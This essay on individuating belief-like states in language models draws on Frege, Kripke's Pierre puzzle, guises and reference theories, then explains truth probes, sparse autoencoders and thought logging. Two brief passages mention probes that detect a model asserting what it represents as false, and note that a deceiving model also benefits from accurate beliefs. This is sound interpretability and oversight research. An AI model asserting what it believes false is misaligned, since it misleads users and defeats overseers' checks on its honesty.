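# When do two belief-like states in a language model count as the same belief? Content, coordination and self-report

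## What it takes for two belief states to be the same

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers have found states inside these models that work somewhat like beliefs, in that they represent something as true and the model's answers depend on them. The term *belief-like state* covers any such state, whether or not it is a belief in the full human sense.

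Suppose a model answers a question about a city correctly when the question uses one of the city's names and wrongly when it uses another. We could describe the model as having a single belief-like state that some questions don't activate, or as having two, one for each name, only one of which is accurate. Which description is right depends on what makes two states the same belief, a problem philosophers discussed in relation to people long before language models existed.

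### Belief and its content

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 or that God exists. People can believe something without thinking about it at the time. Most people believe that they have heads, for example, but hardly ever consider it.

The *content* of a belief is what someone believes. Different attitudes can have the same content. One person may fear that it will rain on Saturday, while a neighbour hopes it will and a weather forecaster believes it will. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the difference between attitudes matters for AI, because a system that represents a war as having broken out is very different from one that has the outbreak of war as its goal. Content is also distinct from wording. In an example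 from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), an English speaker who says "snow is white" and a German who says "Schnee ist weiss" express the same thing, and on the usual view they share a belief. Sharing a belief in this way takes two states, one in each person. Whether a single thinker has one state or two is a harder question.

### Having beliefs and counting them

We can be certain that someone has beliefs about the solar system without being able to say how many. A person who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, yet nobody supposes that he stores all of these in memory. A common explanation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that he stores one belief explicitly and has the rest implicitly, because he could derive them quickly. But quickness is a matter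 of degree, so this explanation draws no sharp line between what he implicitly believes and what he could merely work out.

To *individuate* a belief is to say what makes it the belief it is, and therefore when two states count as the same belief. A theory can explain what it is to believe something without settling this.

The best-known difficulty comes from astronomy. Greek observers called the bright evening star Hesperus and the bright morning star Phosphorus, but both are the planet Venus. In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege pointed out an oddity in such pairs of names: "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was a discovery.

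Suppose a stargazer knows the names Hesperus and Phosphorus but doesn't know that both refer to Venus. She believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening and denies that Phosphorus is. If the content of a belief consists of an object and a property, she accepts and rejects the same content, which looks like a contradiction. But her logic is sound, and she couldn't correct her mistake by reflection alone, because she is missing a fact about astronomy. There is one content here if we count by object and property, but two unrelated beliefs if we count by what she would infer or what would surprise her.

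Frege responded by distinguishing contents more finely. He held that each name comes with a *mode of presentation*, a way of thinking about the object, so the stargazer's two thoughts differ in content. Not everyone accepts that this works in general. One problem for simple versions of the view is the American philosopher Saul Kripke's story of Pierre, who thinks London is pretty under its French name and ugly under its English one.

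### Content alone, or content plus coordination

Two answers remain to be tested. The simpler is that two states are the same belief whenever they have the same content, that is, whenever they represent the same thing as being so. Its defenders can include modes of presentation in content, and so distinguish contents as finely as the stargazer's case requires. The other answer is that two states with the same content may still be different beliefs, because they connect differently with the thinker's other states. This handles the stargazer's case easily, but connections vary from person to person and change whenever a person learns something. If all of them mattered, Shakespeare and a modern physician could hardly share the belief that blood is red. Anyone who gives this answer must therefore explain which connections count.

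The word for the relevant connections is *coordination*, and it can mean two things that are easy to run together.

*Referential coordination* is a relation between thoughts about the same object. Gray (2017), in *Relational Approaches to Frege's Puzzle*, gives the example of Sally, who grew up with Bobby Zimmerman and doesn't realise that he is the singer Bob Dylan. Sally believes that Dylan wrote "Hurricane" and that he wrote "Mozambique", so she is entitled to infer immediately that one person wrote both songs. She also believes that Dylan won a Nobel Prize and that Zimmerman was her childhood friend. But she isn't entitled to infer that her childhood friend won a Nobel Prize, although this is true, without the further premise that Zimmerman is Dylan. Following the philosopher Kit Fine, Gray distinguishes representing things *to be* the same, as an identity statement does, from representing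 them *as* the same, which takes their identity for granted. According to *Thought coordination as concept identity* (2026), two representations are coordinated when the thinker is immediately disposed to treat them as being about one thing, without an intervening representation of identity.

*Functional coordination* is broader. It is the way a state combines with other states in inference, revision and action, whatever the state is about. Suppose two colleagues have both read that it will rain at five, and both say so when asked. One moves the office party indoors, then moves it back outside when the forecast changes. The other leaves his laundry on the line. Both represent that it will rain at five, and the second colleague isn't confused about which rain shower the forecast describes, but his state plays a smaller role in his reasoning and action than a belief normally does.

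An old objection to defining beliefs by behaviour is that a person who likes getting wet will leave the umbrella at home even if they believe it is raining as firmly as anyone else does. Different behaviour therefore shows a difference in two people's beliefs about the rain only if their desires and other beliefs are alike.

The two kinds of coordination overlap, since Sally's inability to combine her thoughts is a gap in her inferences. But neither guarantees the other. For example, Sally's beliefs about Dylan may guide her choice of concerts even if she can't combine them with her beliefs about Zimmerman.

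### Where a language model could hold a belief-like state

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The program first splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) use the example "The cat sat on the". At the start, the list for "sat" carries information only about that word. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "sat" can come to encode that a cat did the sitting. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "mat". The program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the process again. The text the model has to work with at a given moment is its *context*.

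The *weights* of a model are the numerical settings that training produces, and they normally stay the same while people use the model. Its *activations* are the numbers that its layers compute from a particular context, so they change with each new text. Philosophers of mind already had a distinction that fits this fairly well. A person has a standing, or dispositional, belief that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. Someone who is currently judging that France has won more medals than Australia is in an active, or occurrent, state. Chalmers, who gives these examples, places a neural network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights, as do Goldstein and Levinstein.

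The mapping helps us count beliefs. If a model answers ten thousand questions about Paris in a day, each with fresh activations, we need not credit it with ten thousand beliefs. Each set of activations can be the same standing disposition becoming active again.

But content can also enter through the context alone. If a user mentions that her sister has moved to Lisbon, the model can use this for the rest of the conversation without any change to its weights. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, classes the saved activations that make this possible as short-term memory, which need not outlast the session, whereas edits to the weights can carry over into later sessions. The same content may therefore be in the weights, the activations or both. The two sources can also conflict, as when a model whose training ended before an election reads a news report about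 the winner.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong contrary evidence. By that standard, a model in use could have occurrent beliefs, because its activations respond to the context, but lack dispositional ones, because its weights are frozen. Further training changes the weights, so whether it has dispositional beliefs depends on whether it must be able to revise them while in use. Identifying what either kind of state represents also takes special tools, such as probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from the activations. Because many conversations run on the same weights, it is a separate question whether the believer, if there is one, is the trained model or a single conversation.

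### Whether to speak of belief at all

We can set aside the question of consciousness. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) review the main theories of belief and find few that require conscious experience. The exception they discuss is the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that belief consists partly of dispositions to have certain experiences. Even on his view, a system with the right behaviour and patterns of thought but no experience would be a borderline believer.

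Interpretationists, above all Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs when an observer can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, whatever goes on inside it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) offer some support for describing models this way. They asked models for 16 different judgments and decisions about each of 500 cases in three settings, including screening patients for kidney disease. They then tested whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, was enough to predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models it largely was, with predictions scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of ranking accuracy where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Weaker models did much worse.

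A small change in the wording of a question can make a language model behave very differently, which Goldstein and Levinstein regard as potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to such models. Smolin and Wilder's result suggests that this threat shrinks as models improve, at least for the yes-or-no unknowns they used.

Representationalists, who are probably the majority among philosophers of mind, hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content which plays the right part in reasoning and action. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say that theories of representation have converged on two conditions: a state has to carry information about what it represents, and the system has to use that information. Experimenters can test whether a system uses information by intervening on it. When they erased information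 about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) think that belief requires more than this. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but they aren't beliefs about it. Even a genuine representation need not be a belief. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas the states of a model that has only learned to predict text are defective only if they predict badly. On their account, a model can acquire beliefs when later training rewards it for truthful answers. Many chatbots have had such training, unlike the text predictors they are built on.

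Deflationary writers reject talk of belief in language models or allow it only on strict terms. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that the models have unified beliefs and reserves the word for carefully specified functional roles. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two deflationary arguments. The first is that models fail on slight variations of tasks they appeared to have mastered, and the second is that their causal history explains their behaviour without any appeal to a mind. Against the first, they point out that people have predictable lapses too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah, which hardly shows that they have no beliefs about the Bible. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither argument is decisive, and that belief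 is undemanding enough for us to keep attributing it to models in the everyday way until someone gives a specific reason not to.

The choice of theory also affects how we count beliefs. Dennett and Davidson both accept that incompatible interpretations can fit a creature's behaviour equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which beliefs it has, or presumably about how many. A representationalist can count stored representations instead, so two separate records of the same content might be two beliefs even if no behaviour ever revealed the duplication. Chalmers proposes "generalized" attitudes, which do not presuppose a mind and which even a thermostat might have in a small way. This lets us avoid the word "belief", but we still have to decide whether a model with separate records for Hesperus and Phosphorus has one such state or two.

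## Telling beliefs apart by what they represent

If content alone distinguishes beliefs, a thinker has exactly one belief for each content she takes to be true. But philosophers disagree about what a content is, so they can count beliefs differently. For example, a stargazer who doesn't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus might believe both that Hesperus is farther away than the Moon and that Phosphorus is farther away than the Moon. On this view, whether she has one belief or two depends on whether those contents are the same.

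### Worlds, objects and ways of thinking

A possible world is a complete way things could be. On one theory, the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true, or equivalently a function, called an *intension*, from worlds to truth or falsity. Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, gives the example of the thought that all creatures with kidneys have hearts, which is true at a world if every creature there with a kidney also has a heart. Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, so on the usual understanding there is no world in which Hesperus is farther away than the Moon and Phosphorus isn't. The stargazer's two thoughts are therefore true in the same worlds, and on this theory she has one belief.

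Chalmers thinks this leaves something out, because we can consider a world in two ways. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. If we found out that our own lakes had always held XYZ, we should conclude that water is XYZ. But given that our lakes in fact hold H2O, we should say that Twin Earth has no water. A thought therefore has an *epistemic* intension, which covers ways the actual world may turn out to be, and a *subjunctive* one, which covers ways it might have been.

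Chalmers defines the epistemic kind using *scenarios*, which are possible worlds with a person and a time marked in them to settle where the thinker is. A scenario verifies a thought if nobody could rationally accept that the scenario is actual and deny the thought. In one scenario, the evening light and the morning light come from two planets, and only the evening one is farther away than the Moon. The stargazer can't rule this out by reasoning alone. This scenario verifies her thought about Hesperus and falsifies her thought about Phosphorus, so she has two beliefs if we count by epistemic intensions.

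Neither kind of intension can distinguish between beliefs in different mathematical theorems, because a theorem is true in every world and every scenario verifies it. The thought that 2 + 2 = 4 would then have the same content as the thought that there is no largest prime number, and a pupil who already believed the first would not gain a belief by learning Euclid's proof of the second.

We can avoid this by giving contents parts. On a second theory, the content of the stargazer's thought is a structure made up of an object and a property, written ⟨Venus, being farther away than the Moon⟩. The two mathematical thoughts now differ, because only one has the property of being prime among its parts. This theory goes naturally with a view of names called Millianism, after John Stuart Mill. *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief* (Salmon) defines it as the doctrine that the content of a name is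 just the thing it names. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" then both have Venus as their content, so the stargazer has one belief. If she believes that Hesperus is Hesperus, she also believes that Hesperus is Phosphorus, because each content consists of Venus, Venus again and the relation of identity. This implies that the discovery that Hesperus is Phosphorus gave astronomers nothing new to believe, which is hard to accept.

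A third theory, Frege's, replaces the planet in the structure with modes of presentation, or ways of thinking about an object. This gives the stargazer two beliefs, which fits how she reasons. But we need to know when two modes of presentation are the same. If every difference in what people associate with a name mattered, hardly anyone would share a belief about Venus. Counting only the name's public meaning would presumably give two names that translate each other the same mode of presentation, and Kripke's Pierre is a problem for that option.

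### Pierre's two opinions of London

Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears good things about a distant city called "Londres" and concludes "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an unattractive part of London, where he picks up English from his neighbours without ever translating it into French. He learns that the city he lives in is called "London", and he agrees with the sentence "London is not pretty". He never finds out that Londres and London are the same place, and he doesn't take back what he said in French.

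Two plausible principles turn this story into a puzzle. According to the *disquotation principle*, if a normal speaker of English sincerely assents to "p" on reflection, then she believes that p. There is a matching principle for French. According to the *translation principle*, if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into any other language is true too. The steps are:

1. Pierre sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie". By the French disquotation principle, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
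2. By the translation principle, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
3. Pierre sincerely assents to "London is not pretty". By the English disquotation principle, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

So Pierre, who is perfectly logical, believes a proposition and its negation. A stronger version of the disquotation principle adds that a speaker who isn't holding back will assent to "p" *if* she believes that p. Pierre has no inclination to assent to "London is pretty", so by this principle he does not believe that London is pretty. We have already concluded that he does believe it, so our own account of him is now contradictory.

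Kripke's target was a familiar argument against Mill, which Sider sets out in *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*. Lois Lane assents to "Superman can fly" and rejects "Clark Kent can fly". If a name contributed only its bearer to a sentence's meaning, she would believe that Clark Kent can fly, but her rejection seems to show that she doesn't. This argument also infers what someone believes from what she assents to. Pierre's case shows that this inference causes trouble even if we assume nothing about Mill's view. The trouble doesn't depend on translation either. In another of Kripke's examples, a man hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman, and takes them for two people with the same name.

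Kripke refused to accuse Pierre of inconsistency, because Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen". As Salmon reads him, Kripke leaned towards saying it is neither true nor false that Pierre believes London is pretty. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that we have no principled justification for ascribing to Pierre either the belief that London is pretty or the belief that it is not. David Lewis, according to *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, accepted both reports of Pierre's beliefs as true but denied that Pierre believes either of the propositions that "London is pretty" and "London is not pretty" express. Epistemic intensions offer one way to make sense of this. The scenarios that fit Pierre's outlook contain two cities, a pretty one he has heard about and an ugly one he lives in, and such a scenario involves no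 contradiction.

Salmon concludes, as Kripke refused to, that Pierre has contradictory beliefs. He defines a normal speaker as someone who takes each everyday sentence to express what it really does express, and a sincere assent as one caused by the speaker's belief in that content. This makes the weaker disquotation principle true by definition. Pierre is a normal speaker of both languages and assents sincerely in both, so the principle applies to both assents. He is blameless, since no amount of thought would have revealed the conflict to him. The stronger principle is false, because people can be wrong when they conclude that they *don't* believe something.

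The derivation is valid, but it depends on a premise that Salmon regards as trivial, that "Londres est jolie" expresses the same content that "London is not pretty" denies. A follower of Frege could reply that each sentence has a different content for Pierre, who thinks of the city in two ways. Salmon points out an awkward consequence of one such reply. "London is pretty" would be a literal translation of "Londres est jolie", but if we put "Pierre believes that" in front of the English sentence and "Pierre croit que" in front of the French one, the results would no longer be literal translations of each other.

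### Guises

A Millian still has to explain how a rational man can believe a contradiction without noticing. Salmón (2023), in *À Propos de Pierre, Does He . . . or Doesn't He?*, where Nathan Salmon spells his name with an accent, does it with *guises*, which are ways of taking a proposition. He analyses belief as follows:

x believes p if and only if there is a guise g such that x grasps p by means of g, and BEL(x, p, g).

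BEL is a relation of inward assent between a thinker, a proposition and a guise. Pierre assents to the proposition that London is pretty under the guise he associates with "Londres". Under the guise he associates with "London", he withholds assent from the same proposition and assents to its negation. In Salmón's sense, a thinker withholds a belief if there is some guise under which he doesn't assent to the proposition, but he lacks the belief only if he assents to it under no guise at all. We can therefore say without contradiction that Pierre both believes that London is pretty and withholds that belief.

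This also handles a harder version of the puzzle, in which Pierre has no opinion when someone asks him in English whether London is pretty. He suspends judgment on the proposition under one guise and still believes it under the other.

Salmón holds that guises are not part of a belief's content. When we report that Pierre believes London is pretty, we say that he assents under some guise, without specifying which. The object-based theory therefore survives as an account of *what* people believe, but it doesn't settle when two *states* are the same belief. The stargazer stands in the BEL relation to a single content under both her Hesperus guise and her Phosphorus guise. If we count only contents, she has one belief both before and after she learns some astronomy, even though she can now draw conclusions that she couldn't draw before. To capture that change, we have to distinguish beliefs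 by their guises as well as their contents.

The philosopher Sean Crawford tried to do without guises. He suggested that Pierre withholds belief from a proposition by believing that he doesn't believe it. Salmón replies with the case of a man who points at a figure in a large mirror, fails to recognise himself, and concludes that the person over there doesn't believe p. The man now believes of himself that he doesn't believe p, yet he may accept p without reservation. Salmón argues that to exclude such cases, we would have to specify how the man is thinking of himself, which brings back something like a guise.

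Salmón says little about what makes one guise different from another. If Pierre's two guises differ because he isn't disposed to combine the thoughts that go with them, then the relation between those thoughts explains the difference. Some philosophers therefore drop the guises and appeal only to the relation.

### Is sameness of content a matter of degree?

The content view also assumes that we can first establish whether two contents are the same and then use the answer to count beliefs. Stich, in *A Content Theory of Belief*, gives reasons to doubt this. He starts from the theory that a belief is something like a sentence stored in the brain, and that two stored sentences are of the same type when they have the same content. On this theory, if I say that Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury, I mean that she has a stored sentence with the same content as what I would express by saying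 "lead floats on mercury". Stich keeps the general idea without the commitment to sentences, and argues that what we call sameness of content is a similarity that comes in degrees and depends on the context.

One of his examples is Mrs. T, who gradually loses her memory but still says that President McKinley was assassinated. Early in her illness she clearly believes it. By the end she has almost no related beliefs left and seems not to believe it, though there is no point at which the belief stopped. Suppose her husband then appears to be receiving electric shocks, and an experimenter tells her that to stop them she must press the red button if McKinley was assassinated and the green one if he wasn't. If she rushes to the red button, it is hard to deny that she believes McKinley was assassinated.

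Stich says beliefs can be similar in three main ways: they can have similar causes and effects, they can be surrounded by similar beliefs, and the words that express them can refer to the same things. Context determines which kind of similarity matters most. The stargazer's two thoughts refer to exactly the same things, but they differ in their causes, since she sees one light in the evening and the other in the morning, and perhaps also in the beliefs that surround them. We would count them as one belief if we cared only about which planet she was right about, and as two if we wanted to predict when she would look up.

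Stich offers this as an analysis of how we ordinarily talk about belief, and he leaves open whether beliefs exist. If his analysis is right, the choice between content alone and content plus connections is less clear-cut, because we already take connections into account when we judge whether two beliefs have the same content.

### Whether a model's words refer

These theories can count a language model's belief-like states by content only if those states have contents. On the object-based theory, for example, a state with the content that London is pretty has to be about London, but a model that learns only from text has had no contact with the city.

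In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that names in a model's output refer even if models have no mental states. He imagines Martha, who has lived for years on a remote island and has never heard of Barack Obama. A conspiracy theorist then tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Martha can now ask who Obama is or repeat the story, and in doing so she talks about Obama, although her only information about him is false. So a speaker doesn't need accurate information about someone to refer to them by name. On Kripke's causal theory, people first attach a name to someone, as parents do with a baby, and the name then passes along a chain of speakers.

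The difficulty for models is that Kripke also required someone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If I hear about Napoleon and give the name to my pet aardvark, I have started a new chain. Koch replies that this intention serves to secure continuity between old and new uses. Once a speaker has picked up a name, she needn't keep intending anything, as long as she doesn't decide to use it differently. In a model, training secures the continuity, because it makes the model use words as they occur in the training text, and the people who wrote that text used names that already referred to things.

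Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, make a related case but stop short of Koch's conclusion. Their example is Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano. If ants traced the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything. The difference lies in the history of Luke's words, and a model's training text has the same kind of history. But Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community of speakers, and whether it can have the implicit intention to go along with other people's usage, which is undemanding enough that we credit it even to children.

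Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that a language model's words can't have meaning without the right intentions. They start with an ambiguous word. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". What she said seems false, even if everyone around her assumes she meant the cricket bat, so they conclude that her intention helped determine what her word meant. They extend the point to all language, since any string of marks could have belonged to countless possible languages with different meanings. They add that Kripke's own theory requires speakers to intend to defer to earlier speakers, so appealing to a word's history doesn't remove the need for an intention.

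They give several reasons why models lack such intentions. Tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units, and models are trained to predict tokens. They also say that "bat" receives the same list of numbers whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. That is true only when the word enters the model. After a few layers of attention, the list for "bat" can differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket. This weakens the claim that a model has no means of telling the two meanings apart, though it doesn't prove that the model intends either one.

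Another of Hattangadi and Schoubye's examples is harder to answer. They imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the same sentences as English but with wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on ours and produce the same outputs. They conclude that the outputs depend on statistical patterns rather than on meaning. But someone who accepts the lesson of Twin Earth could grant all this and still say that the two models' words refer to different things, just as "water" does on the two planets. The disagreement is over whether a word's history can give it a meaning when the system producing it doesn't intend to follow that history.

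Even if Koch is right, his conclusion is about words in a text. The words in a photocopy also refer, but nobody thinks the photocopier has beliefs. Hattangadi and Schoubye discuss a proposal by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that comes closer to what the content view needs. It says that a system can denote whatever object is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattangadi and Schoubye object that many things have causes without representing them. We also can't use the disquotation principle to infer a model's beliefs from its words. By Salmon's definition, an assent is sincere only if a belief brings it about, so we would need to know that a chatbot had the belief before applying the principle to its "yes".

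### "London" and "Londres" in a model

Suppose a model behaves like Pierre, affirming "Londres est jolie" in French and "London is not pretty" in English, and that it affirms in both languages that the city is on the Thames. Multilingual tests would be needed to find out how often real models contradict themselves across languages like this, but each position has consequences for the imagined case.

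If Koch is right about the words, and the model's internal states are about the same things as its words, then both names refer, through the training text, to the same city. On the object-based theory, the model has contradictory belief-like states about how London looks and a single one about the Thames. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument supports the same conclusion if the model counts as a member of the speech community or meets some other condition for reference. If we add guises, the model still has one content about the Thames but may hold it in two ways.

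On Frege's theory, or if we count by epistemic intensions, the answer depends on how the model learned the names. Pierre never saw anyone translate "Londres" as "London", whereas a model has probably seen the pair many times. If it treats them as interchangeable, it may have only one way of thinking of the city. Its divided answers would then be a real inconsistency, since they couldn't be explained, as Pierre's can, by not knowing that the names refer to the same city. For Stich, the count would vary with our purposes. A translator who wants to know which city the model is describing can treat the two states about the Thames as one, but an engineer who corrects the English answer and finds the French one unchanged has reason to count two.

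Hattangadi and Schoubye would say that there are no contents here to compare. On their view, readers give the model's sentences meaning by treating them as if a competent speaker had produced them, so the contradiction about London arises only in the readers' interpretation. They also ask how a model's single vector for a common name like "Muhammad" could stand for any one of the people who have it. They would ask the same about "London", which is also the name of a city in Ontario.

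The object-based theory explains why a model that gives Pierre's answers must be wrong at least once, since both answers are about the same city. But it assigns the same content to both names regardless of how the model stores what it has learned, so the engineer can't use that content to predict whether correcting one answer will also correct the other.

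## Reading the content of a model's internal states

To apply any of these theories to a real model, we need to find out what its internal states represent. A state is a long list of numbers, with no labels to show what they represent. The two conditions for representation, that a state carries information and that the system uses it, suggest two ways to find out. We can look for what the state correlates with, or we can change the state and see what happens to the model's output.

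Neither a state's correlations nor its effects seem to be enough on their own to identify its content. Chalmers notes that correlation works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and that a state's effects often fit more than one content. Experimenters can therefore combine the two. Chalmers describes a model that had learned to play the board game Othello. Probes could detect from its activations whether a particular square held a black piece. When the experimenters changed the activations to the pattern for a white piece, the model chose moves that suited a white piece there.

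### A truth probe, step by step

A truth probe looks for a difference between the activations that true statements produce and those that false statements produce, whatever the statements are about. The simplest kind is linear, and building one takes four steps:

1. Collect statements that we already know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Two is larger than seven", and label them.
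2. Feed each statement to the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token, because attention can bring information from the whole sentence there. Call this list of numbers *h*.
3. Find a weight vector *w*, with one weight for each activation, that gives true statements high scores and false statements low ones. The score is *w · h* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ.
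4. Choose a threshold *t*. The probe classifies a statement as true if *w · h* > *t*.

Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two true statements produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two false ones produce (0, 2) and (2, 4). The averages are (4, 2) for the true statements and (1, 3) for the false ones. A simple choice for *w* is the difference between these averages, (3, −1). The point halfway between the averages, (2.5, 2.5), scores 3 × 2.5 − 2.5 = 5, so we can use 5 as the threshold. The true statements score 8 and 12, and the false ones −2 and 2. If a new statement produces (4, 3), it scores 9 and the probe classifies it as true.

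The probe never receives the statement itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare its task to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim they are considering.

In 2023, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tested truth probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had developed. The probes had done very well on their original data, which included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When the philosophers added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

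In the numerical example, suppose "Paris is not in France" produces (4, 2) because the model still represents the association between Paris and France. The score is 10, so the probe classifies a false statement as true. The probe has learned to detect a property that coincided with truth in the training data. Many properties could coincide with truth in this way, and Herrmann and Levinstein mention being easy to verify online and being believed by most Westerners.

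These probes hadn't found a general representation of truth, but their failure left open whether models represent truth in some other way. Later in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for representations that would generalize better across different kinds of statement. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating truth from falsehood could differ even between closely related groups, such as affirmative and negated statements about cities. One of Marks and Tegmark's hypotheses was that models track the truth of various types of statement without having a single feature for truth. They also found that probes worked better at later layers for more complex sentences, as we would expect if a model evaluates "A" and "B" before "A and B". Researchers still use probes, for example to check whether a model represents a newly trained falsehood as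 true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, count them among the methods that can detect a model asserting something it represents as false.

### What a belief-like representation has to do

To count as belief-like, a representation must do more than separate true statements from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

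*Accuracy* means that what we decode from the representation should be mostly true on topics where we expect the model to be right, because if a model has beliefs, its true ones should help explain why it performs well. This condition concerns content, since it compares what a state represents with how things are. We can test it only with settled facts, so we can't use "humans have free will" to check whether a probe works, although we might like to know what the model thinks about it.

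*Coherence* concerns relations between states. If the representation marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should treat combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" consistently with their parts. We can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's confidence that it is even and its confidence that it is odd should add up to 1. Coherence alone is not enough to identify beliefs, because other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, are roughly coherent too.

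For Herrmann and Levinstein, coherence also requires giving the same answer to sentences with the same meaning, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". This condition is harder to apply to the stargazer. Her answers about Hesperus and Phosphorus violate it if the content of a name is just the planet, but not if the content also includes a mode of presentation that differs between the two names. We therefore need a theory of content before we can say whether a representation is coherent in this sense.

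*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method should work across subjects. A direction in the activations that stood for truth in geography but falsehood in arithmetic would fail this condition. Uniformity concerns the format of the representation, and Herrmann and Levinstein require it largely for practical reasons. We want to read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers we don't know, and we can do so only if a probe trained on known facts also works on those questions. Herrmann and Levinstein regard Marks and Tegmark's result as weak evidence against uniformity, at least for simple linear probes.

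*Use* means that the model relies on the representation, in the way appropriate to a belief, when working out what to say. Use therefore also concerns relations, here to outputs and whatever else shapes them. Suppose we ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If we push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Such tests are harder to design for belief than for grammar, because a model that aims to inform us and one that aims to deceive us both do better with accurate beliefs but say very different things.

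Two of the four conditions concern more than what a single state represents. But they are conditions for a state to be belief-like, and they don't determine how many beliefs the model has. A model could keep separate records of London's beauty under the city's English and French names, and both records could be accurate, fit with the model's other states and guide its answers. A truth probe would give the same results for "London is pretty" and "Londres est jolie" whether the model had one record or two.

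### Logging a system's thoughts

We can use a truth probe to test whether a model marks a given statement as true, but we have to supply the statement. Chalmers's more ambitious goal, which he calls *thought logging*, is to build a system that takes in the computational facts about an AI and produces a running list of its propositional attitudes. These are attitudes, such as belief and desire, whose content is a proposition. In his simplest example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

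A complete log would be impossible, because the list of implicit beliefs never ends. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are currently active, the most significant ones, or those that match a search. A better log would also record reasons, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it.

Existing tools produce parts of such a log. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large stock. Researchers at Anthropic trained one with 34 million features on one of the company's earlier Claude models, and only about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But a list of active concepts isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs. As Chalmers points out, a system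 in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress on this in 2024. They used one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name the model had bound to which country, and so recovered whole propositions, such as "Greg lives in Italy". Their method works only for the kinds of proposition they built it for.

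If the content of a thought about water depends on which liquid is in the local lakes, as the Twin Earth thought experiment is meant to show, then nobody can read that content from activations alone. Chalmers suggests that a log could also include facts about the environment, or could record a description that doesn't depend on those facts, such as "the clear liquid around here".

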